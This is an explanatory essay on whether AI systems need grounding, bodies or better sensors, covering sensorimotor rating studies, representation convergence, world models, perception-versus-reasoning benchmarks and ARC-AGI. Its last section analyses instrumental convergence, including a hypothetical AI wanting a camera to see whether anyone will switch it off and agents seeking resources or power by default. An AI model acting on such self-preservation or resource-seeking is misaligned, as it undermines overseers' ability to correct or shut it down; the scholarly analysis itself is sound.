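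Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, ran the most thorough comparison of this kind. They took about 4,442 words that large groups of people had already rated and gave four models the same instructions for rating them. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also trained on images. Seven of the ratings, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, weren't about a specific sense or movement. Six were about how much people experience something through a particular sense, such as experiencing a flower by smelling, and five were about how much they experience it through actions with a part of the body, such as moving the torso.

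People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues used that disagreement as the standard. They compared a model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between one person and another. The table counts the ratings on which they found no credible evidence that the model did worse:

| Kind of rating | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini together |
|---|---|---|
| Not about a specific sense or movement | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
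| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

They also checked whether the models arranged words relative to one another as people do. "Pasta" and "roses" may both score highly for smell, but people place "pasta" nearer to "noodles" than to "roses" because pasta and noodles taste and look similar. The models' arrangements matched people's best on the general ratings. For OpenAI's two models, the correlation was about 0.02 lower on the sensory ratings and 0.21 lower on movement. For Google's, it was about 0.24 lower on the sensory ratings and 0.22 lower on movement. One explanation Xu and colleagues suggest for the weak results on movement is that people seldom describe it in words.

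These results are about describing human experience, which is a different task from recognising patterns. A model could misjudge how much people use their hands with a scalpel and still identify every scalpel in a photograph. The ratings also treat each word in isolation, although how much people use their hands with a "bat" depends on whether it is the animal or the sports equipment. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a later collection of human ratings, addresses this by presenting ambiguous words in context.

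### What training on images changed

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 seems to come from training on images. To test this, Xu and colleagues measured how closely each of the 18 ratings was related to vision in people's answers. How easily a thing can be imagined was strongly related to vision, while taste was hardly related at all. The more visual a rating was, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5, and this relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in the improvements. For Gemini compared with PaLM, it accounted for 26%.

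But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little access to the training details to isolate the cause. Their results suggest that something besides images contributed, because agreement with people improved more on taste, which pictures can't convey, than on vision. In the comparisons with individual people, GPT-3.5's agreement on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below the agreement between people, and GPT-4's was 0.05 below. On vision, GPT-3.5's agreement was 1.44 below and GPT-4's was 0.47 above. Pictures may still help a model connect words such as "lemon" and "sour" more reliably.

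Later work makes the role of images even less clear. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) began with GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images as well as text. Its ratings of how visual things are had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, so being able to process images did not guarantee good ratings. They then trained it further on human ratings and tested it on 1,572 concepts. The similarity between its arrangement of the concepts and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the similarity to 0.58 on the English words, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers.

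The model in this experiment got its sensory information from people who had touched and tasted things, not from a new sensor or a body. Training only on Dutch ratings of the senses also improved its ratings of movement, which suggests it already had some relevant knowledge and was using it badly. The improvement was narrow, though. When Wu and colleagues trained a version on similar material in a question-and-answer format, it hardly improved at giving ratings. For the word "shouter", the versions trained on ratings learned to give high scores for hearing and for the mouth, while the question-and-answer version's scores stayed close to the original model's.

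Isolating the effect of images requires training the same network with and without them while holding the text constant. *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, a 2023 review, argues that if models with and without grounding show no measurable difference on a task, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to it. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas came close to such a test in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2024). They trained several kinds of language model on datasets of different sizes, with and without additional training on captioned images. The images helped the models learn word meanings more efficiently, but almost only when there was little text.

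Pictures reduced the amount of text those models needed, but the models could have learned without them. However, the tests were about words. A text-only model can't look at a photograph, so comparing the models on recognising things in photographs would be trivial. The interesting question is whether pictures improve a model's general knowledge of the world. Zhuang and colleagues thought that the methods of the time combined text and images badly, so a better method might get more from the same images.

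*Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* tests whether models trained on images and text more readily match a sentence to a picture showing details that the sentence only implies. For example, someone who reads about a nail in a wall tends to imagine it lying horizontally, although the text doesn't mention its direction. The models were sensitive to implied colour and shape but not to implied size or orientation, so training on images doesn't automatically make a model sensitive to every property that images show.

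### Whether text and image models end up alike

Some researchers think the choice between training on text and training on images will matter less as models improve. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks grow and train on more data, their internal representations converge on a common one, whatever kind of data they learn from. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) illustrates the reasoning by describing pictures and texts as projections of the same underlying reality. A model that inferred this reality from captions would then represent it in much the same way as a model trained on photographs. If the hypothesis is true, better sensors might do little to improve a powerful text model's understanding of the world in general.

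To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with each caption. For each item i, one finds the k most similar pictures according to the vision model, V(i), and the k most similar captions according to the language model, L(i). The score is the share of items that appear in both groups:

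s(i) = |V(i) ∩ L(i)| / k

Suppose k is 3 and item i is a picture of a tabby cat. If the vision model's neighbours are a lynx, a tiger and a striped cushion, and the language model's are a lynx, a tiger and a dog, then s(i) is two-thirds. The overall score is the average of s(i) over all items. Huh and colleagues used k = 10 and found that more capable language models scored higher when compared with vision models.

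*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one typical pair of models on the original 1,024 items, so the models agree on between one and two neighbours out of ten, about 14 times as many as expected by chance. But with so few items, the ten nearest to a given item can be quite unlike it, and both models may pick the same ones because nothing closer is available. When Koepke and colleagues searched among 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. With that many items, the vision model may match a photo of a car to one taken from the same angle, while the language model matches the photo's caption to one about the same make of car, so the two models find good but different matches.

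A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at any level of detail. As a control, they ran the same test on pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, and the agreement stayed stable. Agreement between text and image models also stayed stable when k grew with the collection, which kept the test coarse. They conclude that text and image models agree on broad categories but arrange the details within them differently, and that stronger language models and richer captions don't eliminate this difference.

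Some similarity comes from how the networks are built. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with one another, using another measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1. Untrained models with random values scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612. A high score on that measure is therefore no evidence that two models have learned the same things about the world. As a precaution, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shuffles the captions so that they no longer match their pictures and measures the score that remains. It does this 500 times for each of 204 pairs of language and vision models. However, its main test uses the same 1,024 items, so it can't address the objection about density.

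Other recent results favour the hypothesis. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) finds that the similarities between text and vision models reflect subtle distinctions that people also make. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that newer language models continue to become more like vision models, as long as the captions are clean and informative. Koepke and colleagues found instead that this trend has levelled off, and caption quality may explain part of the difference. Both groups agree, though, that models of different kinds remain much less alike than models of the same kind.

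*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares language and vision models by finding, for each word, the direction of change in a model's internal numbers that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The researchers found that these directions form similar patterns in both kinds of model, so that a single rotation roughly turns one pattern into the other. They took a word's direction from a text-only model, which had never processed an image, rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's internal numbers for one region of an image. The model's output then named a different object in that region. Since the vision-language model had also learned from text, this experiment is weaker evidence about models that learn from images alone.

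A text model can thus learn that a lynx is more like a cat than a lorry, and represent this in much the same way as a vision model does. So far, the two kinds of model have not converged on details that captions seldom mention, such as the angle of a car in a photograph. Even complete convergence would not refute the claim that an AI needs better sensors to judge particular cases, since an AI that knows what pneumonia looks like can't tell from that knowledge alone whether a particular patient has it.

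### Bodies that evolve in a simulation

In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (2021), Agrim Gupta and colleagues simulated animals with different arrangements of limbs and joints. Each animal learned to control its body by trial and error. The more successful animals produced offspring with small changes, such as an extra limb. The offspring inherited the body but not the learned control, so each had to learn to move from scratch.

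Gupta and colleagues evolved populations of simulated bodies in three settings: flat ground, rough terrain, and rough terrain where the bodies also had to push an object to a target. They then gave bodies from all three settings new tasks, such as climbing a slope or avoiding obstacles. Those from the most demanding setting generally learned best. Evolution also favoured bodies that learned faster, apparently because they were more stable and used energy more efficiently.

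This is good evidence that a body can make some movements easier to learn. The simulation supplied the shape of the nearby ground as numbers, so the animals didn't have to recognise a slope in a camera image. Only the body carried over to the new tasks, because the controller started learning from scratch each time. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an animal that had learned to climb would be any better at identifying a hill in a photograph.

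### World models and robots

LeCun's alternative to language models is a world model, which he defines as a system that predicts what will happen next, given the current state of the world and an imagined action (quoted in Brown University, 2026). Predicting the result of an action is close to "doing", the second level of Pearl's ladder of causation.

Training such a model to predict the next frame of a video pixel by pixel works badly. If the camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't determine exactly what will come into view, and the model produces a blurry average of the possibilities, as GraphCast does with storms whose position it can't predict. LeCun's solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One part of the system turns each piece of video into an abstract description, and another predicts the description of a missing piece. The description can leave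 out unpredictable details, such as the path of every droplet when a bottle breaks. The training has to prevent the system from giving every scene the same description, which would make its predictions trivially correct.

V-JEPA 2 (2025), the best known of these systems, trained on a million hours of video and a million images, according to LeCun's slides. The abstract of the paper that introduced it, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, reports strong results at recognising movements and anticipating what people will do next. The researchers then added less than 62 hours of video from robot arms and records of the arms' movements. After this additional training, the system could plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories whose robots it had not trained on.

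The system learned to recognise movements from video before it had any robot data. When the researchers added the robot data, they kept the part that interprets video fixed and trained only a new part that predicts the effects of the arm's movements. The robot data could therefore improve planning but not recognition. This is evidence that a model can learn to recognise movements from video alone, but it doesn't show whether training the whole system on the robot data would have improved recognition.

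Watching may also be enough to learn some common sense about objects. LeCun's slides cite *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed an earlier V-JEPA model pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, in which, say, an object vanished behind a screen. The model's prediction error tended to be higher for the impossible video, and even a version trained on only a week of unique video did better than chance. These models acquired at least a little physical intuition without moving anything, although Ma and Narayanan suspected that embodied experience might be the only practical way to acquire it.

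Robot companies combine watching and acting in different proportions. *AI for the Real World* (Gamble), an interview with LeCun by an investor whose fund backs his company, describes the vision-language-action model as the main alternative to world models. This type of model turns camera images and instructions directly into motor commands. Its training data are scarce because people have to operate robots by hand to produce them. What it learns also tends to be specific to one robot, so a model trained on one arm usually needs a lot of adjustment for another.

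One way round the shortage is to record people instead. Gamble reports that the company Generalist uses about 500,000 hours of physical interaction recorded by devices worn by people doing everyday tasks, roughly the combined waking hours of 31 four-year-olds since birth. Another company, 1X, trains a model first on internet video and then on footage from a person's point of view, and uses a second model to turn the first model's predictions into a robot's movements. Gamble argues that knowledge of how objects fall and slide is the same for every body. If so, recordings of people should work well for teaching robots that knowledge, but less well for teaching them to control a particular hand.

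In these systems, there is clearer evidence that recognition helps movement than the reverse. In an early example, Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), training on images and text from the web helped a robot handle objects that were absent from its robot data. The claim that an AI needs a body to recognise patterns better would have more support if handling objects made a model better at recognising them in other people's photographs.

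Testing whether a body improves pattern recognition would take at least three copies of one network. The first would control a robot and learn from the results. The second would train on exactly the same recordings, including the motor commands, but would not control the robot. The third would train on an equal amount of ordinary video. All three would then take the same recognition tests on photographs and recordings, which would require no movement. If the first did better than the second, controlling the body would matter. If the first two did equally well and both beat the third, the body would be useful as a source of data that other models could share. If all three recognised things equally well but only the first two could control a robot, the physical data would have taught only motor skills.

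Neither Gupta and colleagues' experiment nor the work on V-JEPA 2 makes this comparison, and Gamble gives no recognition scores for the robot companies. A negative result would also need careful interpretation, because a robot that gained nothing from handling objects might have had too poor a sense of touch to learn from them. In the report by Fellous and colleagues, the neuroscience student Matthew Jacobsen argues that poor sensors are limiting robots, and that robots need artificial skin with a much finer sense of touch.

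## Whether seeing or reasoning limits present vision-language models

Vision-language models often fail even when the picture contains everything they need, unlike a robot with a poor sense of touch, which may lack data that no amount of reasoning can replace. A wrong answer can come from misreading the picture or from drawing the wrong conclusion after reading it correctly. To tell which, researchers replace one stage with a better one and count how many errors disappear.

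Suppose a model reads 60% of pictures correctly and, independently of that, reasons correctly 90% of the time. If a correct answer requires both, the model gets 54 out of 100 questions right. Perfect perception would fix 36 of its 46 errors, perfect reasoning would fix 6, and the remaining 4 would need both. Perception is this model's main weakness, but better perception alone could not raise its score above 90%.

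### Puzzles described in words first

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried this on Mini-ARC, Bongard-LOGO and ACRE, three sets of visual puzzles similar to those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Mini-ARC uses smaller grids and simpler rules. In Bongard-LOGO, one group of drawings shares a concept that another group lacks, and the solver decides which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, the solver sees which objects make a board light up and predicts what other sets of objects will do.

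Normally the model receives all the images of a puzzle and answers. In the two-stage version, it first described each image separately, then solved the puzzle using both the images and the descriptions. The rule can only be found by comparing images, so the model cannot work it out during the first stage, which is meant to involve only seeing.

| Puzzles | Model | Success with images only | Success with its own descriptions added |
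|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

On ACRE, Wang and colleagues also had the stronger GPT-4o write the descriptions while the weaker LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning. Success rose from 22% with LLaVA-1.5 alone to 82.5%, compared with 93% when GPT-4o did both. Better descriptions therefore closed 60.5 points of the 71-point gap between the two models.

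The researchers then read the models' written reasoning on a sample of puzzles and assigned each failure to a cause. The table combines misreading the examples with misreading the new image, and failing to find the rule with failing to apply it:

| Puzzles in the sample | Errors with images only | Errors with own descriptions | Errors with GPT-4o's descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from Mini-ARC | 39 perception, 5 reasoning | 24 perception, 13 reasoning | not tested |
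| 100 from Bongard-LOGO | 32 perception, 6 reasoning | 13 perception, 14 reasoning | not tested |
| 50 from ACRE | 32 perception, 6 reasoning | 25 perception, 7 reasoning | 0 perception, 9 reasoning |

With images only, perception accounts for 103 of the 120 errors. But the researchers attributed each error to the earliest step that went wrong, so if a model misread a grid and would also have failed to find the rule, only the misreading was counted. The second column shows that the descriptions removed a net 41 perception errors, but reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34, so the models solved only 24 more puzzles. Their misreadings had hidden some of their reasoning problems.

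### Whether the descriptions only improved perception

Wang and colleagues argue that any gain from a model's own descriptions must come from better perception, because the descriptions don't make the rule easier to find. That seems too strong. Their prompts told the model to attend to the features people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. An image has many features, and knowing which ones the rule is likely to involve is part of finding the rule. Someone who has counted the objects in every picture is already close to the rule "add one object".

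The two-stage version also used more computation, since the model wrote a description of every image before starting on the puzzle. Language models often do better simply because they write more before they answer, so a fairer comparison would have let the one-stage model write just as much.

Neither objection explains the ACRE result with GPT-4o's descriptions very well. LLaVA-1.5 already had extra text when it wrote its own descriptions, yet it scored only 34.5%. GPT-4o's better descriptions added another 48 points. This is the most convincing part of the study, but LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and both were well behind the best models when the paper appeared in December 2025.

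Results for newer models are more mixed. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) tests 16 of them on learning a visual concept from one example that fits it and a few that don't. The researchers knew the true attributes of every image, so they could test each model with perfect perception, by giving it the correct attributes as text, or with perfect reasoning, by passing its own readings of the images to a program that reasons perfectly. The largest model in Google's Gemma 4 family, with 31 billion adjustable values, scored 0.849 with perfect perception and 0.793 with perfect reasoning, so perception limited it at least as much as reasoning did. But ten of the models scored only between 0.46 and 0.69 even with perfect perception, where guessing gives 0.5. All but one of the 16 could apply a rule almost perfectly once they had it, so their difficulty was in working out the rule, and better perception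 could not have helped much with that.

### Two kinds of headroom

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, applied the method of replacing one stage to 4 models and 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each model and benchmark, they began with the set F of questions that the model got wrong, and measured two things:

- Perceptual headroom is |P| / |F|, where P is the set of errors that the model corrects when a stronger model describes the picture for it.
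- Reasoning headroom is |R| / |F|, where R is the set of errors that a stronger model corrects when it works only from the weaker model's description of the picture.

Whoever writes the description has not seen the question, so they cannot deliberately include the answer. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna as the stronger "reference models", and counted an error as corrected if either model corrected it.

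Yang and colleagues tested how much information models lose when they turn a picture into words. They had each model answer from its own description instead of the picture. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the model, so the descriptions kept most of what the models could use.

MathVista is a benchmark of mathematical problems with charts and diagrams, and MME covers a broad range of visual tasks. The results were:

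| Model | MathVista, perceptual | MathVista, reasoning | MME, perceptual | MME, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 24% | 9% | 55% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 15% | 6% | 38% | 47% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 22% | 8% | 55% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18% | 9% | 79% | 51% |

On MathVista, which is meant to test reasoning, better descriptions corrected more errors than better reasoning did for all four models. On MME, reasoning was the larger limit for the two Qwen models, perception was the larger limit for Gemma, and the two were about equal for Llama. A benchmark's name or purpose is therefore not enough to tell what limits a particular model.

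The two percentages overlap because some errors count towards both. For Qwen3-VL-2B on MME they add up to 125%, and the published figures imply that for about half of the errors, either remedy alone would have worked. For these errors, a stronger reasoner could find the answer from the model's own description, and the model itself could find it from a better description. A good description may state something that the model would otherwise have had to work out, so such an error is not clearly one of perception or of reasoning.

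On MathVista the opposite happened, and roughly three-quarters or more of the errors were corrected by neither remedy. In some of these, the model may have both misread a diagram and been unable to do the mathematics, like the 4 errors in the example that needed both remedies. Others may come from the marking, which required the final answer to match the official one exactly.

Both measures depend on the reference models, since a better describer or reasoner would correct more errors. They also gave perception more chances than reasoning. The model had up to four attempts with a better description, because there were two describers and it tried each description both with and without the picture. Reasoning had only two chances, and a success counted only if the reference model could also answer from the original picture. A model that guessed at random among four options would be right at least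 once in four independent attempts 68% of the time. Real models don't guess so randomly, but some of the perceptual headroom is probably luck. The samples were also small, with 200 questions per benchmark, so a model that gets 90% of them right leaves only 20 errors to classify.

Some failures may occur between seeing and reasoning. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, found that models can make simple visual judgments, such as counting objects or locating them, but often struggle when one question requires several of these judgments together. Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. When the researchers stopped the models as soon as the answer seemed ready, output fell by about three-quarters and accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on two benchmarks. *See, Think, Use* (2026) adds a final stage, in which the model has to use the evidence when it answers.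 A chest X-ray model that answers without needing the image fails at this stage, even if it could see the lung well.

### Why rewarding right answers helps reasoning more

Developers improve many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question several times and training makes the higher-reward attempts more likely. Yang and colleagues found that this training helps less on benchmarks where the model has more perceptual headroom, and more where reasoning accounts for more of the correctable errors. Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, had a perceptual headroom of 22% on MATH-Vision, a set of mathematical problems, and 43% on PerceptionBench, which tests fine visual detail. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its MATH-Vision score from 13.5 to 18.1, but its PerceptionBench score fell from 22.7 to 21.3.

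A likely reason is that the reward depends only on the final answer. A model that looks at the right part of a diagram but makes an arithmetic mistake gets the same zero as one that looks at the wrong part. The researchers therefore also trained the model on where to look. They took the best of several attempts at the same question and trained the worse ones to attend to the same parts of the picture. This raised the PerceptionBench score to 24.4 and the average over seven benchmarks from 46.5 to 49.4. The gains are modest, and a trend across seven benchmarks could have other causes, but the model became somewhat better at seeing without any new kind of image.

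### Information that was already in the pixels

The better descriptions in these experiments came from the same images that the weaker models had misread. Since processing an image adds no information about the scene, any error that a better description corrected was due to the model's perception, not the sensor, and fixing it did not require a sharper camera.

A vision-language model can still lose detail from an image before it starts reasoning about it. *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes how viewing a large image whole preserves the context but loses fine detail. Suppose a satellite image is 8,000 pixels wide and the model shrinks it to 1,000. A lorry that was 40 pixels long now covers only 5, and the model may not recognise it. If the model instead crops a region 1,000 pixels wide and looks at that separately, the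 lorry keeps all 40 pixels.

Liu and colleagues built FOVEA, a procedure that helps a model choose which parts of an image to crop before it answers, without further training. Models using it consistently did better than when they answered directly from the whole image, especially on aerial and satellite images where the main difficulty is finding the relevant spot. Where a model gains from cropping, the sensor had recorded the detail, but the model discarded it when it first processed the whole image.

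However, cropping can only recover detail that is already in the original file. If the lorry covered only 5 pixels there, enlarging it would give a bigger blur, and only a better camera or a lower flight would help. A robot could similarly get new detail by walking up to the lorry. Choosing a crop is a little like moving one's eyes, since the model decides what to look at next, but it requires no body and isn't an intervention, because it doesn't change anything in the scene.

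### From 3% to over 90% on ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of ARC puzzles, appeared in 2025. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% that May, but they don't regard scores below 5% as meaningful. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026, according to the *Results* table kept by ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the tests. GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% that November. If perception had been the main obstacle, as Wang and colleagues suspected, the higher scores might be a sign that the models' perception had improved.

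The format of the puzzles makes that unlikely. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* explains that the puzzles are originally lists of whole numbers from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, a model receives a puzzle and returns a grid, and models that can't process images may also take part. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) states that nearly all ARC evaluations, including the ARC Prize competition, present the grids as text. The rise from 3.0% to 92.5% was therefore almost certainly on puzzles given as numbers, without images.

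A model given a puzzle as text doesn't have to read colours from pixels, but it still has to find the shapes. In a grid 30 cells wide, a cell and the one directly below it are 30 numbers apart in the text, so the cells of a vertical line are spread far apart. People find the number version much harder than the coloured one. Some of the improvement on ARC-AGI-2 may therefore be in something like perception, even though no camera or image encoder was involved. Some of it may also come from familiarity. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) warns that models' reasoning still depends on what their training covered, which can inflate scores even when the test puzzles are secret.

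To measure how much the format matters, Beger and colleagues gave models the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC, both as numbers in text and as pictures. With the same amount of reasoning, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles as text and 5.6% as pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 66.0% to 4.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 60.2% to 5.2%. People who saw the puzzles as pictures solved 73%.

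When o3 could also write and run Python code, its score on the pictures rose to 29.2%, probably because it used image-processing software to measure the grids. The pixels were the same, so this is another case where better processing corrected errors without a new sensor. o3 also understood more than its score suggests, since it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the pictures but often failed to produce an exactly correct grid. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports a similar problem, in which models shown a 20 × 20 grid as an image confuse a cell with its neighbours.

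High scores on text puzzles could overstate how well models reason. About 27% of o3's correct answers on these puzzles came with a rule that was wrong or that the puzzle's designers had not intended, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini sorted the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour. Those numbers are arbitrary, and someone who saw only the colours would not have known them.

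These models date from 2025, and pictures have since become less of a disadvantage in at least some systems. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system built on GPT-5.2 that tried both formats. On several puzzles, only the attempts that used pictures produced the right answer. Slightly imprecise pictures worked better than pixel-perfect ones, possibly because the model read a perfect picture cell by cell, like a table.

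ARC-AGI-3, the next version, consists of small games in which the player must discover the rules by acting. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) compares ways of presenting the opening screens of two games. A model scored 3 out of 28 for understanding when given a long text listing of the cells, and 25 when given a picture and a short description of how the objects were arranged. Software had already picked out the objects for that description, so the model did not have to do all the seeing itself. *VISTA* (2026) reports perfect or near-perfect play on the 25 public games by a system that works from images and can go back to inspect earlier ones. The system did about as well with images as with text grids, and needed fewer moves. Developers could have prepared for the games because they are public, but a model that could not read a coloured grid would probably not have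 played so well.

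## Whether a capable AI would seek better sensors and means to act

A system that plays ARC-AGI-3 well has to look for information, but it does so inside the game, with images and moves that the designers provide. According to the seeking claim, a capable AI would go further and try to get better sensors and new means of acting. The claim holds for a given agent if four things are true:

- The agent's goals turn on facts it does not know.
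- Better sensing would change its choices.
- The gain from those choices exceeds the cost of the sensing.
- The agent can recognise this and has some way to act on it.

Any of these can be false of a very intelligent agent. For example, an AI whose only goal is to compute digits of pi needs no facts about the outside world for its calculations, though it might still want a camera to see whether anyone is about to switch it off.

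### What a reading is worth

Suppose an agent must choose between two acts, each equally likely to be right. The right act yields 100 points and the wrong one yields 0, so guessing yields 50 on average. A yes-or-no reading from the noisy pneumonia sensor described earlier is right 69.1% of the time, so following it yields 69.1 on average, 19.1 more than guessing. The better sensor is right 84.1% of the time, so following it yields 34.1 more than guessing. The upgrade is therefore worth 15 points, and the agent should give up 10 points for it but not 20.

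Now suppose the agent already knows that one act is 90% likely to be right. In 100 such cases, the better sensor would correctly point to the other act about 8 times and mistakenly point to it about 14 times. Even when the sensor points to the other act, the act the agent already favoured is still right 63% of the time. The agent should therefore ignore both sensors, so neither has any value to it.

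That result depends on the yes-or-no format. If the agent sees the number behind the reading, an extreme value can change its choice, so the poor sensor is worth 0.1 and the better one 3.0. Two independent yes-or-no readings from the better sensor are worth nothing separately but 4.8 together, because the agent should switch when both point to the other act. An agent that considered each reading separately would wrongly turn both down.

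The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the payoff an agent should expect. If a is an act, x a reading and u the payoff, then

E_x[ max_a E(u | a, x) ] ≥ max_a E(u | a)

On the left, the agent sees the reading and then picks the best act for it, while on the right it picks one act without looking. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has looked can always ignore what it saw. The difference between the two sides is the value of information.

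The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that such models are idealised because they assume that the agent doesn't care about knowledge for its own sake and that other agents can't see into its mind. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes a case where the second assumption fails and an agent gives something up to avoid information.

An AI may sometimes have reason to avoid information. Suppose an AI wants only paperclips and will have to decide whether to hand one over. Someone who has analysed its program, and whose predictions are never wrong, has already given it 100 paperclips if they predicted that it would. Normally they tell the AI their prediction before it decides. Once it knows, it has no reason to hand over the paperclip, so they will have predicted a refusal and it gets nothing. But the AI can give up 90 paperclips to stay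 ignorant. On one theory of rational choice, it will then hand over the single paperclip, because doing so is good evidence that it received the 100, and it ends up with 9 more than it started with. An agent that could bind itself to a plan would not need to stay ignorant. The case is artificial, but developers can copy an AI's program and test how it behaves, which nobody can do with a person.

### When one sensor is better for every goal

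Around 1950 the mathematician David Blackwell showed that one sensor is at least as good as another for every agent, whatever its goals and prior beliefs, if and only if adding noise to the first sensor's readings could imitate the second. In the example, flipping 22% of the better sensor's readings at random makes it right 69.1% of the time, the same as the poorer sensor, so no agent has a reason to prefer the poorer one if both are free.

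Most pairs of instruments cannot be ranked this way. For example, one pneumonia test might catch every case but raise many false alarms, while another raises none but misses many cases. A doctor who fears leaving a patient untreated will prefer the first, and one who fears the side effects of treatment may prefer the second. An X-ray machine and a microphone are even harder to rank. The claim that a capable AI would want better sensors is therefore unclear unless we know the AI's goals or one sensor reveals everything the other does.

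### From useful to sought

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would probably share several basic drives. As Bostrom quotes him, these are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom accepts the underlying idea but thinks the word "drive" wrongly suggests an urge. For example, filing a tax return helps people with many different aims, but nobody has an urge to do it.

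Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals would help agents with many different final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Information comes under cognitive enhancement, and sensors and robots would fit under technology. He also expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to notice that pursuing these goals would help them.

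One of Bostrom's examples suggests that even a modest goal could lead an AI to seek information endlessly. An AI that has to make 32 paperclips makes them, but can't be certain that it counted correctly. It could check again, and then get more resources to check a third time. Bostrom assumes that the AI has nothing better to do and that checking has no relevant downside. A small downside is enough to stop it. Suppose success is worth 100 points and the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that it has failed. A check that let it find and correct any mistake would be worth at most 1 point. If that check leaves a 0.01% chance of failure, the next is worth at most 0.01 points. If the AI loses 0.1 points each time it checks, it should check once and stop.

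Bostrom lists other reasons not to seek knowledge. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need to know much itself, and some agents may have goals that involve staying ignorant. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

### Predictions that ignore the goals

Bostrom infers that most agents would pursue certain things because those things would help them. Gallow objects to this inference. Being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and might well fail. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver milk as soon as possible. Stopping to develop advanced technology would only delay the delivery. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get such things with fewer drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something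 the agent doesn't want, so the reply already assumes something about its desires.

Gallow then asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were picked at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. In larger or longer decisions, three biases appear: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards better technology or cognitive enhancement. If anything, he thinks enhancement leaves more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. A new sensor may similarly leave more to chance, since an agent that already knew what the sensor would show wouldn't need it.

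Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives more support to the claim that a capable AI would seek better sensors and means to act. An agent that looks before choosing can still follow any plan it could have followed without looking, so gathering information never removes an option if looking uses up no resources. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers every option another does and at least one more. On this account, many agents would share the goal of gaining information.

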